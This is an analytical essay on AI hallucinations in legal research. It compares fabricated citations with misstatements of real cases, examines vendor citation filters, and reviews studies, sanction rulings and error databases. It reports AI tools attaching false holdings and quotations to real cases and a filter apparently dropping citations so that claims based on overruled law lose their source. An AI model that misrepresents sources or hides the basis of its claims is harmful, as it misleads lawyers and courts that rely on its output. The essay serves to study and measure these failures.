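The closest evidence to a before-and-after comparison of careful and ordinary reading comes from a law teacher's marking. In LSJ's *The Siren's Song of GenAI*, Armin Alimardani of the University of Wollongong describes assignments by 28 law students who had used AI after training in how to verify it. The students rarely cited wholly invented sources. More often, they cited a real source for something it did not say. One student wrote that autonomous vehicles could remove up to nine in ten cars from urban areas, but the source made that claim about "TaxiBots" combined with high-capacity public transport in a mid-sized European city.

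Alimardani missed several such errors at first and found them only when he spent hours on each assignment comparing every claim with its source, which he says he would not have done without the study. He does not report how many he had missed. *Borderline disaster*, the journal article on the same study, suggests that instruction and guided practice alone may not be enough to stop students from relying too heavily on AI.

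Practicing lawyers report the same difficulty. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender says that the AI tools from Westlaw and Lexis often cite cases that do not support their answers. When asked whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity, for example, a tool gives a reasonable-sounding answer but cites a case that does not say that. Other interviewees also found misleading summaries harder to detect than obvious citation errors.

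Legal experience may even make some errors harder to see, according to *How AI introduces errors into your documents* (Ehrlich, 2026). Ehrlich, an appellate lawyer, argues that proofreading works by recognizing things that look wrong, so it can miss an invented quotation written in a court's own style. An expert fills in what the court ought to have said, which may be exactly what the model made up. Reading more slowly does not help, so the reviewer has to check the quotation against the case itself.

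Ehrlich nearly filed an invented quotation himself. The brief cited and discussed a case accurately, then on the next page attributed to the court a neat sentence it had never written. Because he had checked the earlier references, he had stopped thinking of the case as something to check. He found the error only because he decided to look at that quotation just before the brief went to his paralegal for filing. This suggests that correct citations can lower a reader's guard by themselves, even when no fabrication that might have served as a warning has been removed. If so, a filter that makes every link work could have that effect throughout a brief.

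People may also let errors through by accepting AI changes that make good work worse. Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes a randomized study at the University of Minnesota in which about 100 law students used AI to revise legal memos in the final stage. Weaker drafts often improved, but some of the stronger ones got worse, evidently because students accepted changes they should have rejected. The published summary doesn't include the number or types of those changes.

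### Eight defects and one objection

A flawed motion to dismiss in a trademark case before a Pennsylvania court makes it possible to compare several readers of the same document. The retailer IBSpot.com filed it on November 4, 2025, after a newly hired law clerk researched it with two Lexis products, Lexis+ AI and Protégé. In *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSpot.com Inc*, the judge's opinion on sanctions, Kearney (2026) found that eight authorities in the motion did not support the point, came from the wrong jurisdiction or were misquoted. The only problem the plaintiff's lawyers flagged, two weeks after the filing, was a quotation from Morgan's Home Equipment v. Martucci that does not appear in the decision.

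On these figures, the opposing lawyers caught at most an eighth of the errors, though they may have noticed more and left them out to save space. The eight may not be a complete list, since a footnote leaves open the possibility of others. The opinion calls the citations "fake opinions," but checking whether the cited cases exist would have missed most of the defects it describes.

Two other lawyers could have caught the errors before filing, but neither read the cases. Local counsel simply signed. The lead lawyer had asked the clerk to double-check the citations and took the clerk's word for it.

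On the day the plaintiff flagged the false quotation, the lead lawyer's firm also learned that the clerk had used AI in two other cases without telling anyone. Yet it filed a reply brief a week later without rechecking the motion. The other defects came to light only because the judge's staff had already found them. The obvious error had given these lawyers good reason to read closely, but they did not, and they blamed a lack of time. A filter that removed that error would not have made them less vigilant, because seeing it had not led them to check the rest of the motion.

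### Rare errors and trusted tools

Reviewers may become less vigilant when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and Caruso and colleagues combined visual-search studies of it. In experiments that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, people searching images missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare.

Legal review is only loosely comparable to searching X-rays of suitcases in a laboratory. A weapon is visible in the X-ray, but a reviewer usually can't see that a holding is misstated without opening the cited case. The rarity of errors would therefore have to affect the earlier decision about whether to open the case at all. That decision is slower and more deliberate than a glance at an image, and the risk of sanctions gives lawyers a reason to check that laboratory volunteers don't have. But lawyers can skip a source entirely, whereas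 the volunteers have to examine every image.

Automation bias is a different problem because it can occur even when errors are common. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a tendency to rely blindly on AI recommendations. It does the most damage when people accept a wrong recommendation on a task they would have got right alone.

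Their own experiment shows that a well-designed tool can still help on balance. They studied debt cases in Los Angeles that creditors win because the defendant never responds. Court attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. The researchers examined 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment after a review that involved no AI. They found that 4% had defects serious enough to have prevented judgment and 32% had errors that should have been corrected first.

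The researchers then gave law students an assistant that recommends whether a case meets each requirement and highlights the supporting passage in the original document. In a controlled study with 66 students, those using the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on average per requirement. Average accuracy can rise despite automation bias, because gains where the assistant is right can outweigh losses where it is wrong.

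The highlighted passages may matter a great deal. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, while evidence they could check made them less likely to. A link to the top of a forty-page opinion helps much less than a highlighted sentence. Lawyers could easily take a check mark that confirms only that a case exists as a sign to trust the sentence beside it, though nobody appears to have tested this on them.

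One survey gives some support to the idea that encountering fabrications keeps people alert. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports that, among 380 law students in India, those who had encountered fabricated citations said they checked AI output more often. If the encounters made them more careful, students who use a filtered product would miss that lesson. But students who check more are also more likely to discover fabrications, and a survey taken at one time cannot separate the two explanations.

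## Inspect what a product filter removes and what passes through

Lawyers who use a commercial research product rarely see the model's first draft. Before they see an answer, software has searched a database, limited what the model may cite and run one or more checks on the result. Vendors publish few details, so the steps below describe a typical design. A real product may combine or reorder them.

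In the invented landlord case, a lawyer asks whether a landlord who has accepted late rent for three months can still evict for lateness. The database contains Harlow v. Brandt, which held that accepting late rent for six months waives the right to evict for it. No decision in the database settles the question for three months.

| Step | Errors it can stop | Errors it lets through |
|---|---|---|
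| Retrieval: software fetches passages that resemble the question | Many invented cases; rules the model remembers from before a change in the law | A similar case from the wrong state; failure to find the best case |
| Drafting: the model writes, citing only fetched cases | Any citation to a case outside the fetched set, such as Harlow v. Denning | "Three months is enough," cited to Harlow |
| Linking: software connects each citation to a document | A citation that leads nowhere | A working link to Harlow beside a false sentence |
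| Existence check | A wrong volume number; a name that belongs to another case | Wrong pages, altered quotations, misstated holdings |
| Good-law check | Harlow itself, if a later court had overruled it | A valid case cited for an outdated rule; misstated holdings |

None of these steps compares the finished sentence with the opinion.

### How a false claim gets a real citation

Retrieval helps partly because a model's training ends on a particular date. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) describes a law exam on which OpenAI's o3 model applied the Chevron doctrine, which required courts to defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. The Supreme Court had overruled Chevron in June 2024, a month after the model's knowledge ended. A search of current cases could have found the decision.

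A search can also retrieve the wrong case. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it returned Luther v. Locke, a real case in which a different judge wrote the opinion. The researchers suspect that the search matched "Luther" to the plaintiff, William Luther, and "judge" to the word's many uses in a short order. A rule that limits citations to retrieved cases does not keep a case like this out of the answer.

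The model can misstate a case even when it has the right one. One way to enforce the rule is to have the model pick from a numbered list of documents while the software fills in the case name and reporter number. The model then can't invent a citation, but it still writes the sentence before it. Suppose the Harlow opinion reports the tenant's argument that three months should be enough, and the model mistakes this for the ruling. The model will write "Three months of accepted late rent waives the right to evict," and the software will add a correct citation to Harlow.

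Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research made this kind of mistake with Bragg v. Linden Research, a case about the virtual world Second Life. It answered that the court recognized participants' intellectual property in what they made there, but the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant.

The good-law check can also let an outdated rule through when the cited case is still good law. Asked about abortion restrictions, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" standard from Planned Parenthood v. Casey, a case the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. It cited Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds, which describes Casey and is still good law. Lexis's citator showed a positive symbol next to Reynolds, giving the reader another reason to trust the outdated rule.

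*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal claim is reliable only if the authority supports it for the relevant jurisdiction, date, court and stage of the proceedings, so a full check would have to cover all of these.

### What happens after a citation fails

When a citation fails a check, the software can delete the sentence, refuse to answer, delete only the citation, or have the model try again. Deleting the sentence or refusing to answer adds no misstatements but gives the lawyer less help.

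If a filter deletes only the citation, the reader still sees the claim but not its source. Westlaw's product may have done this in 2024. Magesh and colleagues found numerous answers that stated propositions from overruled or reversed cases without citing those cases. They suspect that the product added citations after drafting and left out any case with a red flag. Westlaw's citator, KeyCite, uses that flag to warn that a case is no longer good law on at least one point. One answer, about when courts of equity can decide other legal issues, included an uncited exception to the general rule. The exception's wording appeared only in a search result below the answer, in a Missouri case that the state's supreme court had overruled on that issue.

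This is the closest the study comes to showing that a filter caused displacement. If the answer had cited the case, the red flag would have warned the reader. The researchers call omitting such citations dangerous because it makes the claims most likely to be false harder to verify. However, they inferred the mechanism from finished answers and never saw the drafts. A careful lawyer might also distrust a legal proposition that has no source. Anyone counting errors per 1,000 cited claims would miss this one, so the measured rate could improve while the false statement stayed in the answer.

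Having the model try again is riskier, because the software keeps whichever draft passes. In the earlier worked example, the filter caught 58 fabrications. If the model rewrites those claims until they pass, at its usual rate of 40 misstatements per 1,000 claims, about 4% of them, or 2.5 claims, will become misstatements. That is below the break-even point of about 4 claims, so the filter still helps.

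But the claims that need rewriting are probably harder than average, since a model has more reason to invent a case when no real one fits. Suppose that on these claims the model fabricates a case 60% of the time, misstates a real one 20% of the time, and gives a sound answer the other 20%. Rewriting until the lookup succeeds rules out fabrications and leaves a misstatement as likely as a sound answer, so 29 of the 58 return as misstatements. Undetected errors then rise from 31 per 1,000 to about 48. In general, the fraction that returns is

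> chance of a misstatement ÷ (chance of a misstatement + chance of a sound answer)

where both chances apply to the claims that failed the check. For the reviewer in the example, rewriting does net harm if the model produces more than one misstatement for every 13 sound answers on those claims. Letting the model reply that it found no authority improves these odds, because that counts as a sound answer. So would a support check on each new draft. The percentages here are invented, but a vendor could measure the real ones from its own logs.

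### The Stanford study

Magesh and colleagues, from Stanford and Yale, released the first systematic test of these products as a preprint in 2024 and published it in a journal in 2025. They publicly registered their 202 legal questions before the evaluation so that they could not choose questions based on which ones the products got wrong. Of these, 80 were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice tests, and 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law. Another 22 contained a false premise, such as a request for a case holding that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from a solar panel. The other 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

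The researchers put the questions to Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Ask Practical Law AI searches only practice guides written by the company's own lawyers. For comparison, the researchers also put the questions to OpenAI's GPT-4, which had no database to search. They instructed it to cite case law and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary.

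They then graded the answers by hand. An answer was correct if it was relevant and contained no false information, even if incomplete. For correct answers, they also judged groundedness, meaning whether the key claims cited legal sources that supported them and applied to the question. For example, the statement that the Constitution protects same-sex marriage is grounded if it cites Obergefell v. Hodges, which recognized that right. It is misgrounded if it cites Miranda v. Arizona, a case about police questioning, and ungrounded if it cites nothing.

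An answer counted as a hallucination if it was incorrect or misgrounded, and as accurate if it was correct and grounded. Refusals and ungrounded answers counted as incomplete. A grader who had not seen the original labels agreed with them on 41 of 48 sampled answers.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
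| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

LLRX reports that GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions. All three products hallucinated less often, two of them partly because they answered less. The final column, calculated from the others, shows that Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate only because it rarely gave a complete answer. Magesh and colleagues found that when Ask Practical Law AI and the Westlaw product did respond, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

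Answer length also affects the comparison. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer answer has more room for errors. The study counts answers with at least one error, so it does not give the number of errors per 1,000 cited claims.

The researchers compared each answer with the documents the product had fetched to suggest why it went wrong. Many hallucinations had more than one cause. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, and sources that did not apply, for example because they came from the wrong jurisdiction, contributed to 38%. In Westlaw's product, the most common cause was faulty reasoning, at 61%. The fetched documents often seemed relevant, but the model misread them. One answer cited Robers v. United States, a Supreme Court decision, for the opposite of what it held about collateral on a fraudulent loan. Another stated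 that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the U.S. Supreme Court on a matter of federal law, which a state court cannot do.

The products did better with users' mistakes. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, contributed to at most 6% of any product's hallucinations. Lexis+ AI corrected a user's false premise about a filing deadline and cited the amended statute. This supports the optimistic view that access to the law reduces substantive errors as well as invented citations.

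The researchers call the remaining errors potentially insidious because finding them often requires checking whether the cited source supports the claim. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, a summary of the study, suggests that a real but unsupportive source may be "even more pernicious" than an invented case. This claim is about reviewers, whom the study did not test, but the automated checkers' results on planted errors are consistent with it.

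### Promises and replies

The researchers and the vendors disagree partly about what "hallucination" means. LexisNexis promised hallucination-free linked citations, and Magesh and colleagues point out that a product could meet that standard by linking to Brown v. Board of Education in every answer. LexisNexis may not have kept even that narrow promise, since the researchers mention a 2024 report that Lexis+ AI had cited cases from 2025. At Thomson Reuters, one executive seemed to use "hallucination" only for invented authorities, while another defined it as plausible answers that are completely false.

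The first version of the study quoted Mike Dahn, Westlaw's head of product management, as saying that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero." LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) objected that he was talking about Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, which the researchers had not tested. They had tested Ask Practical Law AI, and Thomson Reuters protested in a statement carried by infoDOCKET that this product was not meant for research in primary law. The company had turned down three requests for access to AI-Assisted Research and granted it only after the first version came out. When the researchers tested AI-Assisted Research, it hallucinated nearly twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

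Thomson Reuters replied in June 2024 that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). The company argued that the study used kinds of questions that its customers rarely or never ask. The researchers agree that they made their questions deliberately challenging and that their rates are not estimates for everyday use.

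The gap between 90% and the study's 42% may also be smaller than it looks, because the study counted incomplete answers as failures. If Thomson Reuters counted only false answers as errors, the fairer comparison is the 67% of Westlaw answers that contained no hallucination, which still leaves a large difference. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) quotes another legal blog's complaint that the company did not release the test data.

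The two sides disagree most about how easily lawyers will find the errors. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024) considers a wrong reference in an otherwise correct answer low-risk because the researcher will notice it when reading the source. He also thinks a single wrong statement in an otherwise correct answer is usually obvious, since it contradicts the rest. Entirely wrong answers worry him more. He calls them quite rare but concedes that reading the cited sources does not always expose them. He writes that lawyers would have to check every answer even if the error rate were 1%.

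Dahn's argument holds for lawyers who read the cases they cite. He rejects the lawyer in Mata as a standard for judging research tools because that lawyer read none of the cases he cited. But the lawyers who signed the IBSpot motion did not read the cases they cited either.

### Why the totals cannot show displacement

The study did not compare any product with and without its filter. The closest comparison is between Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and GPT-4, because the Westlaw product appears to have run on GPT-4. But Westlaw had added retrieval, its own instructions and perhaps other checks, while GPT-4 answered without retrieval and was instructed not to hedge.

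The totals also don't show whether the Westlaw product misstated real sources more or less often than GPT-4. GPT-4 hallucinated in 43% of its answers and the Westlaw product in 33%. Suppose all of the Westlaw product's hallucinated answers misstated a real source. Misstatements would then be less common in the Westlaw product if more than about three-quarters of GPT-4's hallucinated answers also misstated one, and more common if fewer did. Magesh and colleagues sorted the causes of the three products' errors but not GPT-4's.

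They have released the answers and grades for about half the questions, so someone could classify GPT-4's errors and compare them with the other products' answers to the same questions. This would show whether the other products make misstatements where GPT-4 invented a case. It would not separate the effect of a filter from that of a better search or different instructions.

### Product tests in 2025 and 2026

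Later evaluations cover newer products but give less detail about errors. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested three legal research tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT with web search, and lawyers working without generative AI, on 200 questions that law firms supplied. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what produced them. The legal tools scored 78% to 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%. The legal tools averaged 6 points more than ChatGPT for the quality of their cited sources. Overall, the lawyers scored 69% and the AI products scored 74% to 78%.

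The accuracy scores are averages on a scale of zero to three, with partial credit for flawed answers, so they do not give the share of wrong answers, although LLRX takes them to mean that about one answer in five contains an error. The citation scores do not show whether displacement occurred, because an answer can score one out of three either for citing a case that does not support it or for leaving out a citation it needed.

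The largest vendors are missing from the published results. Vals AI lets companies withdraw before publication, and at least one major vendor took the test and then withheld its scores, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). If vendors with poor results are more likely to withdraw, the published scores overstate how well the industry's products perform.

A randomized trial comes closer to measuring errors that survive review. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) had upper-level law students complete six legal assignments with no AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview (a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering), or with Vincent AI (a legal tool that uses retrieval). The trial had 127 students, according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025). The assignments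 completed with Vincent contained 3 hallucinations in total, and those completed with o1-preview contained 11.

Vincent users produced roughly as many hallucinations as students without AI, according to the preprint's abstract. Vincent's maker, vLex, advertised the result in *Ready for Primetime* (2025) as fewer hallucinations than humans. Both AI tools improved the overall quality of the work on four of the six assignments, but the evidence that they improved its accuracy was mixed.

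This result counts somewhat against large-scale displacement. If Vincent had replaced invented cases with many misstatements that graders could recognize, its total should have been well above that of students without AI. However, LawNext gives no breakdown by type, and the total would omit any misstatement that both the student and the grader missed. The two tools also differ in more than retrieval, and they produced only 14 hallucinations between them, so a few more or fewer would change the comparison.

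### Real cases in a CoCounsel brief

All the products in the Stanford study predate CoCounsel Legal, the AI platform that Thomson Reuters launched in August 2025. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, examined two briefs that a lawyer had drafted with CoCounsel. The court had appointed the lawyer to represent a man appealing his sentence. The lawyer had a staff member upload documents to produce a first draft, then worked on it for six hours.

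The three citations that troubled the judges were to real authorities, but none of those authorities contained the quoted words. The briefs also misdescribed two earlier decisions on longer sentences for leaders of a crime. They claimed that the court had reversed an increase in United States v. Washington, when it had upheld the increase. In United States v. Anthony, the court had struck down an increase, but over a method of counting that was irrelevant to the appeal. The lawyer conceded that AI had produced the false quotations. The court removed him from the case, denied him payment and referred him for possible discipline.

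An existence check would have passed all of those citations. The judges first became suspicious because of the file's name, "CoCounsel Skill Results," which the lawyer could have changed. They found the bad citations when they reviewed the briefs.

Farris shows that misstatements can get past a current product and its user, but not how often they do or what CoCounsel would have written without its safeguards. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions another federal case, from October 2026, in which the person who wrote several filings admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

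### What vendors say their checks verify

Advertising for current products is often vaguer than the 2024 promises. Ju's *Redline comparison for AI legal research at small US law firms* presents "Fiduciary-Grade AI" as Thomson Reuters' standard for how AI should work in high-stakes professions. A buyer cannot tell from the phrase whether any software compares a sentence with the opinion it cites. LexisNexis was more precise when it released the second generation of Lexis+ AI in 2024. It said it was not promising perfection, only that all linked citations would be free of hallucinations, as it had promised before. LexisNexis also plans to label suspect citations in its database, which is different from checking each new answer before a lawyer sees it.

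A buyer can ask the vendor whether any check reads the cited opinion, and whether the software removes the sentence, removes only the citation, or writes a new draft when a citation fails a check. If the software writes new drafts, the vendor should be able to produce a sample of rejected claims with their replacements. A lawyer could then read the cited cases and count how many replacements are misstatements.

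## Count errors by type across model generations and court records

If displacement were occurring, misstatements per 1,000 cited claims would rise as developers suppressed fabrications. Several groups have counted fabrications across model generations, but nobody appears to have counted misstatements in the same documents. Court records cover both types, but only in filings where someone caught an error.

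### Eight versions of ChatGPT

Liu and colleagues at Princeton gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. Each had once been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, so self-represented litigants and many lawyers probably used them. The prompts called for documents like those in which courts had found invented citations. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up in CourtListener and Westlaw. As before, only nonexistent cases and mismatched names counted as hallucinations.

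About 25% of GPT-3.5's citations failed this test. The rate fell to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, an increase too large to attribute to chance. Fabrications are still much rarer than in 2023, but the improvement came early and has partly reversed.

Newer models also cited more cases per document, and those cases were less well known. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 had more than 500 later citations, compared with 105 for one version of GPT-4o. The GPT-4o family cited the least-known cases but had the lowest fabrication rates, so obscurity alone does not explain the later rise in fabrications.

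Misstatements may still be harder to catch when they concern obscure cases. Without opening the opinion, most lawyers would notice that a brief was wrong to cite Miranda v. Arizona as a case about bail, but few would know what a court held in a decision with 105 later citations. Reviewers could therefore catch a smaller share of misstatements even if the models made no more of them and the reviewers stayed just as suspicious.

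The experiment did not count misstatements, but even a small increase in them would have mattered. Fabrications fell by about 238 per 1,000 citations between GPT-3.5 and the best version of GPT-4o. For the reviewer in the worked example, whose break-even point was about 7%, an extra 17 misstatements per 1,000 citations would cancel the benefit. If misstatements started at the example's 40 per 1,000, a researcher would have to check roughly 2,500 citations from each model against the opinions to detect that increase reliably. The Princeton experiment produced about 1,000 per model.

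### Models tested in 2026

Current models still make many errors when they answer legal questions. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) ranked 33 models on 500 questions drawn from Thai court decisions. Its leaderboard reports hallucinated citations separately from answer quality.

The best model scored 7.78 out of 10 on the rubric that Thai bar examiners use. An answer can lose marks for a wrong verdict or incomplete reasoning as well as for misstatements, so the score does not show how many misstatements the model made.

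A count of nonexistent citations is also likely to be lower for statutes than for case law. A code numbers its sections in sequence, so a model that guesses a number will usually land on a real section. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for legal agents, illustrates this with China's Civil Code, which has 1,260 articles. A citation to Article 1300 is a fabrication, while citing Article 1062 as the rule on joint marital debts is a misstatement, because that article governs joint marital property. The benchmark classifies the two errors separately, as a comparison between model generations would need to do.

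A measure that only compares section numbers misses errors where a model cites the correct section but applies the wrong version of the rule. In one Thai case, decided in 2014, a woman claimed her dead sister's old-age payment from the Social Security Fund. She lost because the statute then in force did not list siblings among the heirs. Parliament added siblings in 2015, so a model that reads today's text answers that she should win, citing the same section as the court. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 open-weight models the current text instead of the text in force at the time, their scores fell by 0.45 points on questions where the rule had changed.

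*Commit or Abstain?* comes closer to testing whether newer models attach wrong holdings to real American cases. Each model read a passage citing a case and chose from a list the holding that the citing court had attributed to that case. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, the list omitted the right holding, so the correct answer was "none." GPT-4o-mini picked a wrong holding in 85.6% of those questions and GPT-6 Luna in 67.1%.

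That fall supports the optimistic view, since OpenAI's newer small model made fewer errors of a kind that resembles misstatement. But error rates varied more by developer than by model age. Among current models, Gemini 3.8 Flash picked a wrong holding 37.8% of the time, compared with 81.1% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Choosing from a list of similar holdings differs from drafting a brief, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often misstatements occur in real documents.

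### What courts have recorded

*AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, is the best-known record of errors in real filings. It lists decisions worldwide in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, along with some in which AI use was only alleged. Charlotin codes the material as fabricated, falsely quoted, misrepresented or based on outdated law. False quotations and misrepresentations of legal sources are both misstatements.

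The list grew from 719 incidents in December 2025, according to Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026), to 2,184 on October 12, 2026, according to the legal data company Vaquill. A week later the total was 2,203. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that 933 of those cases, or 42%, involved a real authority that did not support the point it was cited for.

Published tallies say little about how the types have changed from year to year. Social Science Space ranks fabricated citations first up to December 2025, ahead of misrepresented precedents and false quotations, but gives no percentages. A short stretch of the database allows a closer look. Charlotin had listed 50 decisions dated January 9 to 23, 2026 by late that month, with these codes:

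| Code | Decisions with at least one | Individual items |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 47 (94%) | 92 |
| Falsely quoted | 10 (20%) | 22 |
| Misrepresented | 17 (34%) | 38 |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because one filing can contain several types of error. Mata, for example, has ten fabricated items, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations. Fabrications appear in 94% of these decisions but make up only about 60% of the items. A few items concern exhibits rather than legal sources.

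Of the 24 decisions with a false quotation or a misrepresentation, 21 also had a fabrication. Careless use of the same tool could have produced both kinds of error. But readers may also miss misstatements when no fabrication prompts them to check the filing, which would keep filings that contain only misstatements out of the database. The database is not enough to distinguish these two explanations.

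In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, a federal appeals court decision from February 2026, Elrod (2026) wrote that AI errors are now often invented quotations or legal rules credited to real cases, and that these are harder to recognize than fake cases. The court found such errors in the brief before it, identifying 16 fabricated quotations and 5 other misrepresentations. One of the five claimed that an earlier decision had reversed a sanction that it had actually affirmed.

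This is a judge's impression, and the January decisions support only part of it. Nearly half of the decisions involved misstatements, but only three involved no fabrication. Three of the five earliest entries in the database, all from April to June 2023, also include misrepresented material, so misstatements are not new.

### Why a rising share in court records would prove little

A count of error types by year could show misstatements growing from a small share of the record to most of it. The filter in the worked example would produce that result without adding any misstatements. Before the filter, the reviewer catches 57 fabrications and 12 misstatements per 1,000 claims, so misstatements are 17% of the errors caught. Afterwards, the reviewer catches about 2 fabrications and the same 12 misstatements, so the share rises to 86%. If ten of the removed fabrications had been replaced by misstatements,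 the share would be 89%.

Raw numbers have a different problem, which is that nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings there are. Vaquill counted 4 American entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. No plausible change in the models could account for a ninetyfold rise. More lawyers used AI, and because the record contains only "the instances when someone got caught," as UNC Law Library puts it, the count also rose as more judges and opponents looked for errors.

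Courts can also change what they look for. A judge who has dealt with one fake case may start comparing quotations with opinions, which would add misstatements to the record even if filings contained no more than before. Other courts don't look closely. In Mendez v. City of Topeka, the court did not determine whether the brief contained hallucinations. Charlotin's checking software found at least two, along with several misrepresentations, but the entry is coded only for fabrication.

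Corrections can also hide errors from the count. In Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, an Oregon case, someone deleted fake cases from a filing but left in the statements of law they had supposedly supported. The court called this a coverup, according to Vaquill. If a filing first arrived in that edited form, it would contain no fake cases and its uncited statements would not misrepresent any source, so a count of bad citations could miss them.

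The mix of errors in court records may also depend on who filed the documents. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) attributes 64% of the British entries to people without lawyers and 18% to lawyers or law firms. Lee, a barrister, warns that these figures describe the collection, not how often each group makes errors. If self-represented litigants mostly use free chatbots while lawyers use products with citation filters, a shift in who gets caught would change the mix of errors even if the tools stayed the same.

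Separating the entries by tool would help, but courts seldom identify the tool. By Vaquill's count, only 117 of 587 American entries involving lawyers name one, and roughly 30 to 40 of those name a product sold to lawyers. Even with a complete table of error types by year, researchers could not compare filings that had passed through a filter with filings that had not.

### Audits of academic references

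Scientific references are easier to check in bulk because public databases list most published papers. Audits of these references sort errors by type but disagree about which type is most common. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in four fields and collected 69,557. Of those the databases could not confirm, 58.3% were probably real papers, 31% were near misses and 6% resembled no known paper. By contrast, *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* classified 66% of its 100 fabricated NeurIPS citations as wholly invented and 27% as mixtures of real and invented details.

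The studies start from different definitions. Naser scored each reference by its resemblance to the closest real paper:

> score = 0.6 × title match + 0.2 × author match + 0.2 × year match

The audit scored each match from 0 to 100 and counted any reference below 80 as hallucinated, including those from 65 to 79, which it labeled "probable real." A model with web search checked 75 references from that range and found that 71 were genuine. Most of the "hallucinations" in this audit are therefore real papers that a model cited imperfectly or that the matching software failed to confirm. The NeurIPS list should contain few of these, because the detection company GPTZero had people review the flagged references first.

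The gap remains even without the "probable real" band, since only about 14% of the remaining references resemble no known paper. The scoring formula may explain part of the remaining gap. For example, an invented paper that shares half its title words and its year with a real paper, but none of its authors, scores 0.6 × 50 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 100 = 50, which makes it a near miss. It would probably count as a total fabrication in the NeurIPS study. An invented title will often resemble a real one because there are millions to compare it against.

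The samples also differ. Naser took references straight from the models. The NeurIPS citations had got past the papers' authors and several reviewers before an automated detector flagged them. Authors may fix a slightly wrong reference when they look up the paper, and a detector may not flag one that closely resembles a real title. Either would raise the proportion of pure inventions in the NeurIPS sample. One person classified all 100 citations and found features of more than one category in each, so another reader might have classified them differently.

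Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, used a third definition. They searched for the titles of 111 million references and counted only the increase in unmatched titles over the rate before language models. They estimated 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 across four collections of papers. Subtracting the earlier rate removes ordinary typing errors and gaps in the databases. But their definition excludes real titles with invented authors, which the NeurIPS study would include as partial corruptions.

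Fabrications in published papers increased most steeply from mid-2024, around when the Princeton experiment recorded its lowest fabrication rate. The two studies cover different fields, but the timing suggests that how people use the models strongly affects how many fabrications reach finished documents. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI search and research assistants, which generate citations automatically, may have contributed.

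They also estimated how many bad references journals remove. Among 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references, 85.3% of those references remained in the published version. Some were probably real works missing from the databases, which editors had no reason to delete. But if journals do catch only about 15% of fabrications, they catch far fewer than the reviewer in the worked example, who caught 95%. If they also caught 30% of misstatements, as that reviewer did, replacing every fabrication with a misstatement would slightly reduce the number of undetected errors.

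Naser's figures allow a comparison by type between older and newer small models from the same company:

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 3.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| References given | 7,824 | 3,555 | 7,745 | 6,834 |
| Close to a real paper (65–79) | 28.6% | 2.1% | 29.6% | 34.0% |
| Weaker match or none (below 65) | 16.7% | 9.3% | 19.2% | 22.8% |

Both kinds of error fell in OpenAI's newer model and rose in Anthropic's, so neither model made fewer errors of one kind but more of the other. Among OpenAI's unconfirmed references, the share with a weak match or no match grew from 37% to 82%, but these are the errors that are easiest to find with a database search.

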